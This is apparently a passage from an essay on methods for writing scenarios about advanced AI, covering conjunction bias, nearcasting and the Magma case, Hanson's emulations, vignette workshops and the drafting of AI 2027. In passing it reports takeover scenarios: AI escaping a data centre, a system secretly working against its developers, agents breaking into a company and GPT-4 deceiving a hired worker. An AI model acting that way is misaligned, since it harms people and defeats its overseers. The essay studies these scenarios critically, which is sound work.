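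Loosemore has another objection, which matters more for scenarios. People who read only about a flood may never have thought of an earthquake as a cause. Those who read the longer statement learn of that possibility, so they have good reason to raise their estimate.

In a made-up example, a forecaster who hasn't thought about Poland puts the chance of a break in relations at 0.1 percent. She then reads a question that mentions an invasion. She thinks an invasion has a 2 percent chance of happening and would lead to a break one time in four, so she puts the chance of both at 0.5 percent. If these figures are sound, she should also raise her estimate of a break for any reason to at least 0.5 percent. Her mistake was the original 0.1 percent, and the added detail helped her find it.

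Loosemore suggested this explanation but had not tested it. It fits the finding that a motive has the most effect when readers wouldn't have thought of it at once. It also fits the smaller gap for oil, which Tversky and Kahneman suspect arose because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. But it doesn't explain the Poland result well, because Poland had been under martial law since December 1981 and professional forecasters in July 1982 can hardly have needed much reminding of it. It doesn't explain the Linda result either, since those students saw both statements side by side.

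A detailed scenario may show readers a route to disaster that they had overlooked, which is what Katja Grace wanted when she asked for concrete takeover mechanisms. It may also persuade them merely because its parts fit together. Readers probably experience both effects and find them hard to tell apart.

### How detail lowers belief

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. Sherman and colleagues studied how people judged their chances of catching a disease, and concluded that imagining it could raise or lower the estimate, depending on how easy it was to imagine.

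Details that clash also make a story harder to believe. Tversky and Kahneman described a man called Bill as unimaginative, compulsive and generally lifeless. Most people thought he was more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz, although a combination of details can't be more likely than any one of them. When the details contradicted each other, people avoided this mistake. They thought Bill was less likely to play jazz and be bored by music than to fit either description.

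A detail seems to make a story more believable if it fits the reader's picture of the world, and less believable if it conflicts with it. That picture may be a poor guide to dangers without precedent. In research that Yudkowsky summarises, managers on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the limit of what they needed to worry about. Someone who has seen computers cause only small accidents may set a similar limit for AI.

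Many readers get part of their picture of advanced AI from films. In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, a 2024 article in his newsletter Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee complains that stories of AI doom simplify events the way films do. He still thinks it is silly to dismiss a scenario as science fiction, because self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago.

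His example is *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing and the breaking of the German Enigma codes. In the film, Turing leads a team of about six, has a sudden idea in a bar, and races back to his machine to break the codes within minutes. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, cryptographers already understood the idea he has in the bar, and Turing and his colleagues refined their methods over months.

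Lee finds the same simplifications in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI may improve itself from modest to vast abilities within days or even minutes and then gain control of the world. Lee argues that there will be no single turning point, because companies already use AI to prepare the data for its successors. He also argues that there will be no AI genius working alone. Meta credited 736 people with helping create its Llama 3.1 models, up from about 170 for Llama 2. Many customers would also run copies of any powerful system and could use them to defend themselves.

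Lee acknowledges that other writers have described slower disasters involving billions of AI systems. He objects to those stories for a different reason, saying that they give AI systems human traits such as greed and ambition.

His criticism is strongest where the missing people could change the ending. If rival companies and suspicious engineers would probably stop the AI, leaving them out hides the story's weakest step. Other omissions just save space, as in *The Imitation Game*, which is wrong about the bar and the size of the team but right that the British broke Enigma. Unlike an author writing about AI, the filmmakers knew how the real events turned out.

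An author who follows Lee's advice and adds engineers, rivals and regulators may make the story seem more like history to a reader such as Lee, but each addition also makes the story less likely to come true exactly as written.

### Whether resemblance to fiction counts against a scenario

*Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, addresses the simpler objection that AI disaster is just science fiction. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, though he got the details wrong and had them burn for days. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to develop an atomic bomb before Germany did. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine that Roosevelt had first read about such bombs in Wells's novel and dismissed the letter as fiction.

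They conclude that a prediction's appearance in fiction is no evidence for or against it, because novelists are neither reliably right nor reliably wrong. Wells is a hand-picked success, and many other novelists predicted things that never happened. But one success is enough to refute the rule that whatever appears in a novel must be false. Lee agrees with them on this point.

A better version of the objection concerns how authors come up with their scenarios. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that science fiction has shaped the ideas of several generations of scientists and engineers, and has made some concepts attractive regardless of their merit. He allows that it can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but doubts that it can supply valid foresight, because its authors write drama for a popular audience. If an author describes a robot army because films have made robot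 armies easy to imagine, the choice is little evidence of which route is likely. As Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, readers would still need to look at the author's reasons before rejecting the scenario.

People simplify true stories about AI in the same way. The Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) examines a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television. In his version, OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep bots off a website, so it hired a worker online and told him it had a vision impairment. The transcripts show that researchers had told the model to hire a worker, given it an account and a false name, and reminded it of its task halfway through. Harari left the researchers out, as the makers of *The Imitation Game* left out most of Bletchley Park. One studio audience gasped at his version, so a film-like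 story doesn't put everyone off.

### Why a realistic story may sound contrived

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a scenario can be too easy to believe. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they write that the real future will be full of messy, accidental details, each of which would strain belief in a story. Readers would find such a story confusing, because real events don't follow a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares leave most of these details out of their own story, which is why they call it less realistic.

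A person in 1925 who was told about the modern world would struggle to understand obesity, for example. If he had known hunger, he might ask how people who were not rich could eat too much. The answer would involve refrigerators, cars and cheap processed food, which he might never have used. He would much more easily believe in a future with faster trains and a wireless set in every home, a story that would have been true but would have left out most of what changed.

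In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that several hundred AI agents under test had together broken into an outside company the month before. If a scenario written in 2022 had included this, many readers would probably have suspected it was a device to get the plot moving.

People easily underestimate how strange such an event would have seemed beforehand. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, based on a real lawsuit, about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge. Of the people given only what the city knew at the time, 76 percent thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. A second group was also told that a flood had happened, and 57 percent of them thought it had been likely enough to make the city negligent. Telling another group to avoid hindsight made no difference.

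The real future may well be strange, but authors can invent any number of strange futures that will never happen, so strangeness is not a sign of truth. A reader who rejects a particular bizarre story will usually be right. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the rule that "nothing ever happens", which they think works well most of the time but fails at some of the most important moments in history. Still, their argument weakens the common inference that a scenario must be wrong because it sounds odd.

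### Which reaction to expect

The evidence that added detail makes a prediction seem more likely is strongest for short statements that include a fitting cause. Tversky and Kahneman tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems and found the effect among experts as well as students. However, they chose the problems to produce errors, so their figures don't show how common the error is in ordinary reading. The forecasters they tested in Istanbul judged a single sentence, while someone who spends an hour with a long scenario has more time to become convinced and to find mistakes.

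There is less evidence that strange or film-like details put readers off. The disease study supports the general idea that things that are hard to imagine seem less likely. Lee, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from examples. None of the experiments described here used a story about advanced AI.

If readers judge a story by how well it fits their expectations, the same detail should affect different readers differently. The benefits scandal of 2031 will probably convince someone who knows little about ministries, because it gives the signature law an obvious cause. An official who has worked through such a scandal may remember that her government paid compensation and did not change the law, so the scandal makes the story less believable to her. The readers least able to check the details are therefore likely to believe the story most.

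## Keeping the surrounding world close to the present

The simplest way to make fewer guesses about the surrounding world is to change less of it. Yudkowsky and Soares did this by starting their story as early as they could. In August 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, turned this approach into a method he called nearcasting.

### Nearcasting

Karnofsky tried to work out what people should do now about transformative AI. He uses the term for AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly, mainly by automating nearly all the work that advances science and technology. He had trouble recommending anything, because an action that helps in one version of the future can do harm in another. For example, helping a careful company move faster is a good idea if the main danger is careless rivals, but a bad idea if the main danger is developing AI too quickly.

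He suggested answering such questions by assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise fairly similar to today's. In the version he used, companies build it soon, with methods much like their current ones. The name comes from the "Now-Cast" of the website FiveThirtyEight, which estimated who would win an election if it were held that day. This is easier than predicting the actual winner, because nothing can happen in the meantime.

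Karnofsky chose a near date for its possible benefits, not because he thought it likely. In a related piece he put the chance of such AI within about fifteen years at more than 10 percent. He called all the benefits speculative. One is that once people have an answer for the near case, they can ask how a later arrival would change it. The near case also matters in its own right, since a world that gets transformative AI soon will have little time to react and will depend more on thinking done beforehand. Finally, people can repeat the exercise as the world changes and compare their conclusions. Karnofsky admitted that this wasn't a good way to learn from experience, but he thought any way of doing so was hard to find.

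One reader of the post objected that the name is an overstatement. Election nowcasters have a track record and find out fairly soon how well they did, unlike people who imagine transformative AI.

Karnofsky had a similar reservation, since people may be quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures and most of what humanity knows best comes from observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later, but he still thought too few people were trying. One reason was that past futurists, whose record others cite against the whole activity, rarely gave probabilities.

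A nearcaster also has to judge which parts of a scenario are reliable enough to act on. Karnofsky compares this to weather forecasting, where he would predict that the planet will warm over the coming decades but not whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now. He also trusts predictions of a technology's capabilities and price more than predictions of which products people will use. So he is more comfortable claiming that AI able to do a scientist's work would transform the economy than guessing what companies will sell a few years before such AI exists. When he needed a product for one of his stories, he picked automated customer service and told readers it was only a simple example.

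### The Magma case

His worked example is about Magma, an AI company that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had invented for an earlier analysis. He made these assumptions:

- Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. They haven't already built it without noticing.
- They train it by "human feedback on diverse tasks". The AI attempts many kinds of task, people approve or disapprove of the results, and training adjusts the AI so that it earns approval more often.
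- Magma can delay using the AI by 6 to 24 months to make it safer, without much worry that a competitor will release something similar and less safe in that time.
- Little else has changed. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial economic effect, but it can't fully automate research, economic growth is below 30 percent a year, and people still understand little of what happens inside an AI model.

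The delay needs a reason, and Karnofsky offers two. Magma may be well ahead in money, talent or algorithms, or its closest competitors may be about as cautious as it is.

Since Karnofsky has so little to describe, he can concentrate on Magma's decision. If the company deploys AI with harmful goals, it may cause a catastrophe, and if it waits too long, somebody else may cause one. He then asks what Magma could do while it waits. It could give the AI more accurate feedback, use some AI systems to look for faults in others, or give an AI the chance to seize control of a simulated environment and see whether it does.

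His sequel, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, required more invention. It adds an imaginary body called IAIA, which tracks transformative AI projects and tries to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. IAIA could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed agency. The sequel also assumes that Magma and IAIA both act for humanity's good and trust each other. According to a footnote, the 6 to 24 months are Magma's lead over its competitors, and the story could take longer because Magma keeps trying to stay ahead. He writes that the world may already be very unfamiliar by the last of the sequel's three phases. The method therefore lets an author start the story without inventing a world, but the author still has to invent one by the end.

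### The assumption that comes with an unchanged world

If the world still looks like today's when transformative AI is a year away, it has had no time to change gradually. If AI had developed more slowly, AI that could do a third of a scientist's work would have spread through laboratories before anyone built AI that could do all of it, and governments and companies would have had years to adjust. In the Magma case, most of that change has to happen quickly after the story begins.

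Karnofsky acknowledges that his assumptions together imply a fast takeoff, and that reality will probably differ from his scenario in this respect. He expected the change to come much faster than most people imagine, though not quite as fast as in the scenario. By takeoff he means the transition from a world like today's to a radically different one, which begins before AI reaches human level. The Magma assumptions don't settle how fast AI would then go from human level to far beyond it.

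An author who avoids several small guesses may therefore make one large one, and the resulting story isn't necessarily more probable. To use invented numbers, if seven guesses each have a probability of 0.9 given the ones before, the probability that all seven are true is about 0.48. A single assumption with a probability of 0.3 is less likely to be true, although it gives readers much less to argue with.

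Karnofsky accepted this drawback partly because a few momentous decisions are easier to picture than a long series of minor ones, such as a company's twentieth decision that year about whether to release a slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous system. He also thought a fast takeoff was more likely if transformative AI came soon, so a story that contains both is less improbable than it looks.

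But the assumption affects the advice. Magma has one big decision to make and a delay in which to prepare for it. If AI improves gradually, there may be no single big decision, and a plan for using the delay well wouldn't much help a company that releases a new system every few months. Karnofsky later wrote two stories in which things go well, one with a fairly gradual takeoff and the other with a more sudden one. He mentions them in *Success without dignity*, which argues that humanity might avoid an AI takeover even if it handles the problem badly. Writing the story at both speeds is probably the best check available, because advice that works in both doesn't depend on the fast takeoff.

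### Two forecasts about the same company

In a follow-up, the forecaster Eli Lifland and a co-author accepted the Magma assumptions and each estimated the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Lifland estimated 25 percent and his co-author 56 percent. They also estimated where those figures might end up after a few months of full-time thought. Lifland's range was 10 to 50 percent, and his co-author's was 42 to 78 percent.

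Lifland was more than 95 percent confident that Magma would eventually need an AI that people could safely put in full control of the future. He listed four ways to get one and added up their probabilities:

| Route | Probability |
|---|---|
| Theoretical insights that nobody foresees | 10% |
| A theory of how reliable agents work, roughly along lines some researchers already pursue | 5% |
| A makeshift method that turns out to work completely | 5% |
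| Tools for reading an AI's internal workings, which let people redirect its goals | 5% |

His co-author assumed, for simplicity, that an AI that does what its operators intend would be enough to avoid catastrophe. She thought there was a 10 to 60 percent chance of getting one without months of extra work. If that failed, she gave Magma a 50 percent chance of having useful AI assistants. She estimated its chance of avoiding catastrophe at 50 to 90 percent with useful assistants and 10 percent without them. The midpoints of her ranges give an overall chance of about 61 percent, and her own model, which used the full ranges, gave 56 percent.

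The two forecasters assumed the same date, company, training method and length of delay, so none of these can explain the gap between their numbers. Much of the gap comes from their disagreement about what kind of AI would be safe enough. A reader could hardly have found this out if each forecaster had invented a different company and decade. Nearcasting helped to locate the disagreement but didn't resolve it, and neither number is well supported. The two had also written a post together, and people who hadn't might have differed by more.

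The shared case also led Lifland and his co-author to suggest that companies agree in advance to deploy whichever AI turns out to be safest, whoever built it. Suppose one company has a 10 percent chance of producing an AI with the right goals, and a less careful company has a 4 percent chance. Luck plays a large part, so when the first company tests its AI, it may well conclude that its own chance has fallen below the other company's.

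Lifland and his co-author doubted the delay, though. It could be more than two years if companies cooperate, or less than six months if they compete and spy on each other. A delay of 6 to 24 months might be the least likely case. Both writers also worried that readers would take stories like this one too seriously.

### The 2022 assumptions in late 2026

More than four years later, some of the Magma assumptions look better than they did, and others look worse.

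At least one real company has publicly said roughly what Magma's leaders believe. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the prediction and gives reasons for scepticism. The Magma case requires a good reason to expect such AI, and a company's announcement doesn't show that there is one.

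The training assumption is now only partly true. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky wrote that the most capable models of the time were trained largely on existing data, with "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning" (training by reward). He found this fairly reassuring because it gave an AI few chances to earn rewards by deceiving people, but he guessed that the situation would get worse. Companies have since made reinforcement learning a large part of training. A computer often gives the reward, for example by checking whether a program runs, so training still works by trial and error but depends less on human approval.

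Karnofsky himself has given evidence against the idea that competitors would be cautious. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that too many people in AI don't want to slow down, and that if Anthropic left the race, its competitors would be delighted. He works at Anthropic and has a financial stake in it, and the argument helps to justify working there. A company that was far ahead might still be able to delay. Attitudes to speed can change within months, so this assumption needs checking more often than the others.

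The assumption that little else has changed is now the most outdated. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) lists what AI systems have done since March 2023, including passing a bar exam, reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and helping to write new mathematical proofs. In June 2026 the British government's science office, GO-Science, wrote in *AI Scenarios 2030* that advanced AI had already transformed software development and cybersecurity. Economic growth is still nowhere near 30 percent a year, so Karnofsky's limit has held, but a story set in the offices of 2022 would now be out of date.

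A nearcast written in 2026 strains plausibility less than one written in 2022, because it can begin in a world where AI already does much of the programming, and the jump from there to transformative AI is smaller. As AI changes the world further, assuming "a world otherwise similar to today's" implies a less sudden takeoff.

### Changing one technology and working out the rest

The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), limits invention in another way, by changing one technology and then letting the world change as much as standard theories suggest it would. The technology is the brain emulation, or "em", a computer model made by scanning a human brain in enough detail that the model thinks and behaves like the person. According to MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson called emulations a good guess for the source of the next great economic transition, some time in the next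 century.

Much of the book's economics follows from how easy ems are to copy. Suppose, with invented figures, that running an em costs $2 an hour and that employers pay $30 an hour for its work. Whoever owns the computer earns $28 an hour from each copy, and so has a reason to make more. As the copies compete for jobs, pay falls until it is close to $2. People can't live on that, so they lose nearly all paid work to ems. The economy grows extremely fast, because anyone can produce new skilled workers as quickly as the computers to run them. Hanson thinks it might double every few weeks. People who own shares, land or buildings become rich.

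He also infers that ems would live in vast virtual cities, form clans with copies of themselves, rank one another by how fast they run, and return to religious attitudes more typical of farming societies.

Hanson doesn't claim that all this will happen. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that nobody knows which disruptive technologies will come when, so people should describe many scenarios, apply theory to each, and use betting markets to estimate their chances. He argued that if the future deserves a hundred books, any scenario with at least a 1 percent chance deserves one of them. This is a reasonable defence of his choice of subject, but it doesn't show that his inferences about ems are correct.

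An interviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* had never met a vision of a future society as coherent as Hanson's. His ideas can still be hard to accept at first. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), says he usually first responds to Hanson's research with "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about it for years.

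Caplan made several criticisms of Hanson's book at Econlib (2016), some of them about its wording. He objects that Hanson writes of robots dominating the world and sidelining ordinary humans, when Hanson is predicting great prosperity for humans. In Caplan's view, the ems would dominate humans about as much as employees dominate shareholders. In another Econlib post, Caplan complains that only about 2 percent of the book covers those humans' lives.

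Caplan's most serious objection is that the results depend on whose brains people copy, a question no standard theory answers. He expects employers to choose the most robot-like people they can find and treat the copies as slaves. In that case, he thinks at least 90 percent of Hanson's details are wrong and discussing the love lives of ems is silly.

Hanson replied by asking what standard his critics were using. He invited them to compare him with tenured social science professors given the same task, and to rank him on both the accuracy and the number of his forecasts. At Econlib, Caplan put him at the 20th percentile for accuracy. Nobody has built an em, so neither of them can check. Hanson's question is still fair, because every detailed account of the distant future will be wrong in many places, and the useful comparison is with what someone else could have written.

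Caplan's objection weakens some parts of the book more than others. The cost of an hour's work falls to the cost of running a copy whether the copied person is lively or dull and whether the em is an employee or a slave. But the book's predictions about clans and religion depend heavily on who was copied. An author using this method should therefore expect the first few inferences to be much safer than the later ones.

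Like nearcasting, the method has a hidden assumption, which is that brain emulation will arrive before any other technology transforms the economy. Other technologies will advance during the century engineers spend learning to emulate brains, and one of them may transform the economy first. The leading AI systems of 2026 learned from text and other data rather than being made by scanning a brain. Hanson's inferences from cheap copying still apply to them, since they are also software, but his inferences from human nature may not.

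### Applying both methods to the labour ministry

A nearcaster would move the labour ministry scene from 2035 to next year. The ministry would have its present staff, laws and computers, and the 40,000 claims would be an ordinary backlog. The official would still have her job because nobody would have had time to abolish it. The author wouldn't have to guess the unemployment rate in the 2030s, the price of robots or the chance of a war. But the ministry's AI would have gone from helping clerks to replacing them within about a year, which affects the central claim that officials approve decisions they can't check. Perhaps she can't check them only because the change was so sudden, and a ministry with five years to prepare would have found a way. The author should also write a slower version to see whether she still signs batches she hasn't read.

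Hanson's method would keep the date of 2035 and change only the price of office work, to 25 cents an hour. If the official took six minutes to read each claim, the batch would take her 4,000 hours, or two working years. At $25 an hour she would cost $100,000, while AI working at the same speed could review every claim for $1,000. A ministry with a limited budget will therefore let AI do the checking and have people read as little as the law allows, which supports the central claim without a story about a particular supplier. The same reasoning suggests that the claimants are former clerks who own nothing, while those who own shares or houses may be doing well. But the author can't use economics to predict whether parliament will keep the law that requires a human signature, just as Hanson couldn't use it to predict whose brains people would copy, so the author still has to choose.

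## Writing the story step by step and letting others challenge it

A scenario writer can start from today and ask at each step what every government, company and person in the story would probably do, or can choose the ending first and look for events that would produce it. Working backward easily leads to contrivance, because the writer picks each event for how well it serves the ending rather than how likely it is.

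### Forward from today, or back from the ending

Suppose the author of the labour ministry story wants it to end with an official approving 40,000 decisions she hasn't read. A cyberattack could destroy the ministry's own records, so that only the AI supplier has a copy and nobody can check anything. Or the government could cut the ministry's staff a little every year while claims increase, until nobody has time to read them. With invented numbers:

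| Event | Probability that it happens | Probability that it leads to the ending | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack destroys the records | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| Staff numbers fall while claims rise | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The ministry is about twenty times as likely to have reached this ending through the staff cuts as through the cyberattack. But an author working backward may well choose the cyberattack, because it makes the ending nearly certain.

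Working backward does little harm if the author keeps both probabilities in mind, but the author can easily forget to ask how likely the event would have seemed to someone who didn't know the ending.

Planners sometimes deliberately work backward from a target, asking what would have to happen to reach it. This method, called backcasting, is useful for checking whether any believable route exists, but it gives little evidence about which future is likely.

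An author who works forward and always chooses the most likely next event will write a story with too few surprises. Even if each of twenty steps has a 90 percent chance of going as expected, the chance that all of them do is only about 12 percent. So a story without surprises may be the most probable single story and still be unlike most possible futures.

### Drafting, objecting and amending

An author working alone also forgets people. Someone thinking about an AI company's next move may forget an opposition party, an insurer, or a foreign ministry, and other readers will often notice the omission.

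The *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), run by the research group AI Impacts, collects vignettes, which are short, concrete future histories. An author writes a draft, asks for comments on how realistic it is, revises it in response, and repeats the last two steps until the objections die down. AI Impacts hoped to find out whether abstract views about AI, including predictions of extinction and proposals for safety, had any plausible concrete version, and to notice themes that recur across stories.

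*Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* announced an online gathering in June 2021, organised by Katja Grace with Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Participants would write plausible future histories, read one another's, and criticise the implausible parts. The announcement gave two sample objections. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" The other was that an author who has twenty nations promise one another not to build a certain kind of AI should explain why and how they do it. Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views, and those who preferred to criticise didn't have to write a story.

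One reader posted a vignette in the comments under the announcement. In it, AI produces ideologies so persuasive that neighbours fight small civil wars, research institutions fill with ideologues, and chipmakers struggle to match their earlier quality. The technology then disappears because the people who developed it hadn't shared it widely. A critic would probably question the disappearance first, because many people in a world of warring ideologues would want their own copy of a machine that makes converts, and the story is plausible only if all of them would fail to get one.

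An author can respond to such an objection by adding a reason or by changing what happens. Suppose a draft of the ministry story has officials start approving claims in batches in 2028, and a reader asks whether the clerks' union would strike. The author could write that the union's leader was ill that month. This keeps the plot intact but adds a coincidence, and a few more like it will make the story contrived. Or the author could let the strike happen and ask how the ministry would end it. The ministry might promise that a person will sign every decision. The story then has a reason for the signature law that doesn't depend on a scandal, and the author has learned one way such a law could come about. Changing what happens takes more work, because everything after the strike may have to change too.

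The method has no safeguard against a biased choice of stories. AI Impacts said it had no systematic way of choosing which scenarios people would draft. A story also isn't proven realistic when critics stop objecting, since they may be tired, or may all be computer experts who don't know how government ministries work.

In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a 2025 interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo recalled that people at the workshop had understood the task in different ways, though he warned that his memory was poor. Some wrote a dated timeline starting in the present, while many others invented a character and described a day in 2035. A timeline is much easier to criticise. If a story opens in 2035, readers can't say when the government should have acted, because the author has skipped the years in which it could have. The ministry scene has the same defect.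 Its author would do better to write the dated history first, let readers criticise it, and only then describe the official's morning.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo turned his own timeline into a post called "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published on 6 August 2021, six weeks after the workshop. He thinks he wrote the first version in a couple of hours and then spent roughly two months working on it half-time. The post describes how AI develops year by year from 2022. By his own account, it got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall.

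He argues that an author learns things by writing this way. When he reached the years in which everybody talks to chatbots, he had to consider what would happen when the chatbots were asked about their own feelings and opinions. He supposed that companies would train them to give approved answers, that this would make them dull, and that customers would then demand more personality. He says he thought about all this only because he was going through the years one at a time.

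The story stops in 2026. Kokotajlo had meant to continue "all the way to AGI and beyond, but chickened out", he explains in an introduction that a user named Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Continuing is hard because each step by then depends on what AI can do, what people do with it and what governments do about both, and the author has already guessed all of these for the earlier years.

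### How AI 2027 was drafted

Kokotajlo tried again with a team. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story that goes from unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 to AI systems that are better than people at everything by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, one of the two Magma forecasters, worked on it for a couple of months before others joined. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over.

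For 2025 and 2026, they relied heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 onward, AI in the story speeds up AI research, so the trends change, and they warn that this part is much less predictable. Kokotajlo told Sun that when they reached this part, they stopped writing and ran tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies or AI systems and make their decisions as the scenario unfolds. They considered turning one of these games directly into the story, but decided to write their own story and borrow ideas from the games.

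His favourite borrowed idea is the lie detector, which the authors had not thought about until a player in one game asked whether highly capable AI could design a reliable one. The organisers thought it probably could. Two rival governments could now test each other's leaders every day for treaty violations, which made a treaty easier to trust. The American president also used the device to test his own officials for loyalty. Many failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed.

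The draft that became *AI 2027* dates from December 2024. More than a hundred people commented on it at the end of that month, in the largest of several rounds of feedback. The team then spent a couple of months answering the comments and building the website, while the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo said the project took five people working full-time for more than half a year, and later in the same conversation said it took a whole year.

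Published counts of the scenario's tabletop exercises and reviewers differ. The scenario's introduction mentions about 25 exercises and more than 100 people who gave feedback, among them dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in the technical side of AI. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the scenario drew on "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of participants, and hundreds of people reviewed the text. The team has run its exercise more than 30 times. These figures can all be true, since they may come from different dates and count different things, but anyone who quotes one should say which one they are using.

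Even with a hundred reviewers, parts of the story remained guesses. The team asked congressional staff and people at Washington think tanks what they expected to happen in politics. According to Kokotajlo, nobody knew, so the team picked the best guess, and J. D. Vance wins the 2028 presidential election in the story. In an earlier draft, SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, became law. The real bill did not pass into law, and the published version has basically no meaningful regulation.

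### Two endings

In the story, researchers at the leading AI company suspect in autumn 2027 that its newest system is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. In the ending the authors wrote first, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The authors write that they weren't trying to reach any particular ending and chose what seemed most plausible at each point.

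They wrote the more hopeful ending differently. They kept the story up to the committee's decision, then asked what would most likely happen if people remained in control. This method works backward from a chosen outcome, but it keeps the starting point fixed and considers how likely each step is. They warn that they do not recommend everything people do in this ending.

An author with no particular ending in mind can still be biased, because someone who already expects disaster will tend to find each step toward it likely. The best check is to have someone with different expectations write a story from the same starting point. *AI 2027* invited alternatives, and *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) responded with a story that proceeds season by season from the summer of 2025.

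In both *AI 2027* and *A Medium Scenario*, AI agents do more and more of the programming during 2026, and young programmers struggle to find work. The stories differ on whether AI can speed up AI research. In *AI 2027*, AI can triple the leading company's rate of progress on algorithms by January 2027. In *A Medium Scenario*, AI handles most office work by the spring of 2027 but still does AI research badly and at great expense. That story therefore has no sudden leap in ability, and the trouble comes from unemployment and from social media full of addictive AI-made videos. A reader who compares the two can see which assumption to investigate. Kokotajlo gives this as a main reason for writing dated scenarios, which let two people see where their stories diverge and roughly when they will find out who was right.

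The team offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Only about 15 people had entered by the time of the interview, and Kokotajlo considered most of their work weak. In one entry, everything was normal until a superintelligent AI suddenly broke out of a data centre and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved to global government. Kokotajlo allowed that either might happen, but marked both down for plausibility. Both seem to have the typical fault of a story written backward, in which one event causes the whole outcome and nobody reacts to it as people usually would.

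A much shorter version of the exercise takes an afternoon. Kokotajlo has given groups three hours to write a scenario each and another hour to read one another's. At one such event the organisers taped the scenarios to a wall, from the fastest AI progress to the slowest, so that people could walk along it and find someone to argue with. Writers can also keep *AI 2027* up to the first step they don't believe and rewrite the rest.

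Other scenario writers regularly seek criticism of their work. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, revised its AI scenarios over several months in response to feedback from an independent group of experts. Its researchers also joined the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group whose members meet regularly to criticise one another's scenarios.

### Fiction written to entertain or to prove a point

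When Sun asked how *AI 2027* differed from science fiction, Kokotajlo answered that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because it is written to entertain or to prove a point, not to represent reality correctly. He said that he and his colleagues were trying to guess what would happen, and that they hoped readers would draw lessons from the result but had no particular lesson in mind when they wrote it.

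In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), Shahar Avin, who studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge, gives more reasons why fiction about AI is a poor guide. He shares Grba's concern that fiction writers write for a popular audience. He adds that stories are easier to follow if the AI has a body, so they feature many robots and few computer networks. The most popular works get most of the attention, and they leave out many people's perspectives. Hardly anyone holds a novelist responsible for a misleading picture of the future. The ministry story illustrates the problem with preferring AI that has a body. An official approving a batch of files would make a dull film, but it may be a fairly likely way for people to lose control of a decision.

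Alexander did rewrite *AI 2027* to be entertaining, but according to Kokotajlo, this affected how the story was told and left the events as the team's best guess. If so, the order of work matters, because an author who settles the events before making them readable is less tempted to choose events for being exciting. Readers can look for events that don't support the author's conclusion, or ask to see the drafts, since they can't inspect the author's intentions.

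AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* lists stories about advanced AI and labels each as a vignette under revision, other work meant to improve understanding of the future, or mainstream entertainment. It also gives each a rough recommendation based partly on realism. A film can rate well for conveying one useful idea, even if its plot is a poor model for a scenario.

### The worldbuilding contest

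The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, deliberately asked for stories with a point in its 2022 worldbuilding contest. Entrants all had to follow the same rules in specifying a world with advanced AI. The institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* explains that media depictions of the future were "overwhelmingly dystopian" and that the contest was meant to inspire positive ones. The institute hoped that detailed roadmaps to a desirable future would lead people to start real projects.

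Common rules make it easier to see where entrants really disagree, as the shared Magma case did for two forecasters. But the institute also required the ending to be hopeful, so entrants had to work backward from a good future. A course the institute lists for 2025 teaches this method, called backcasting, and combines it with worldbuilding to produce scenarios of 2035.

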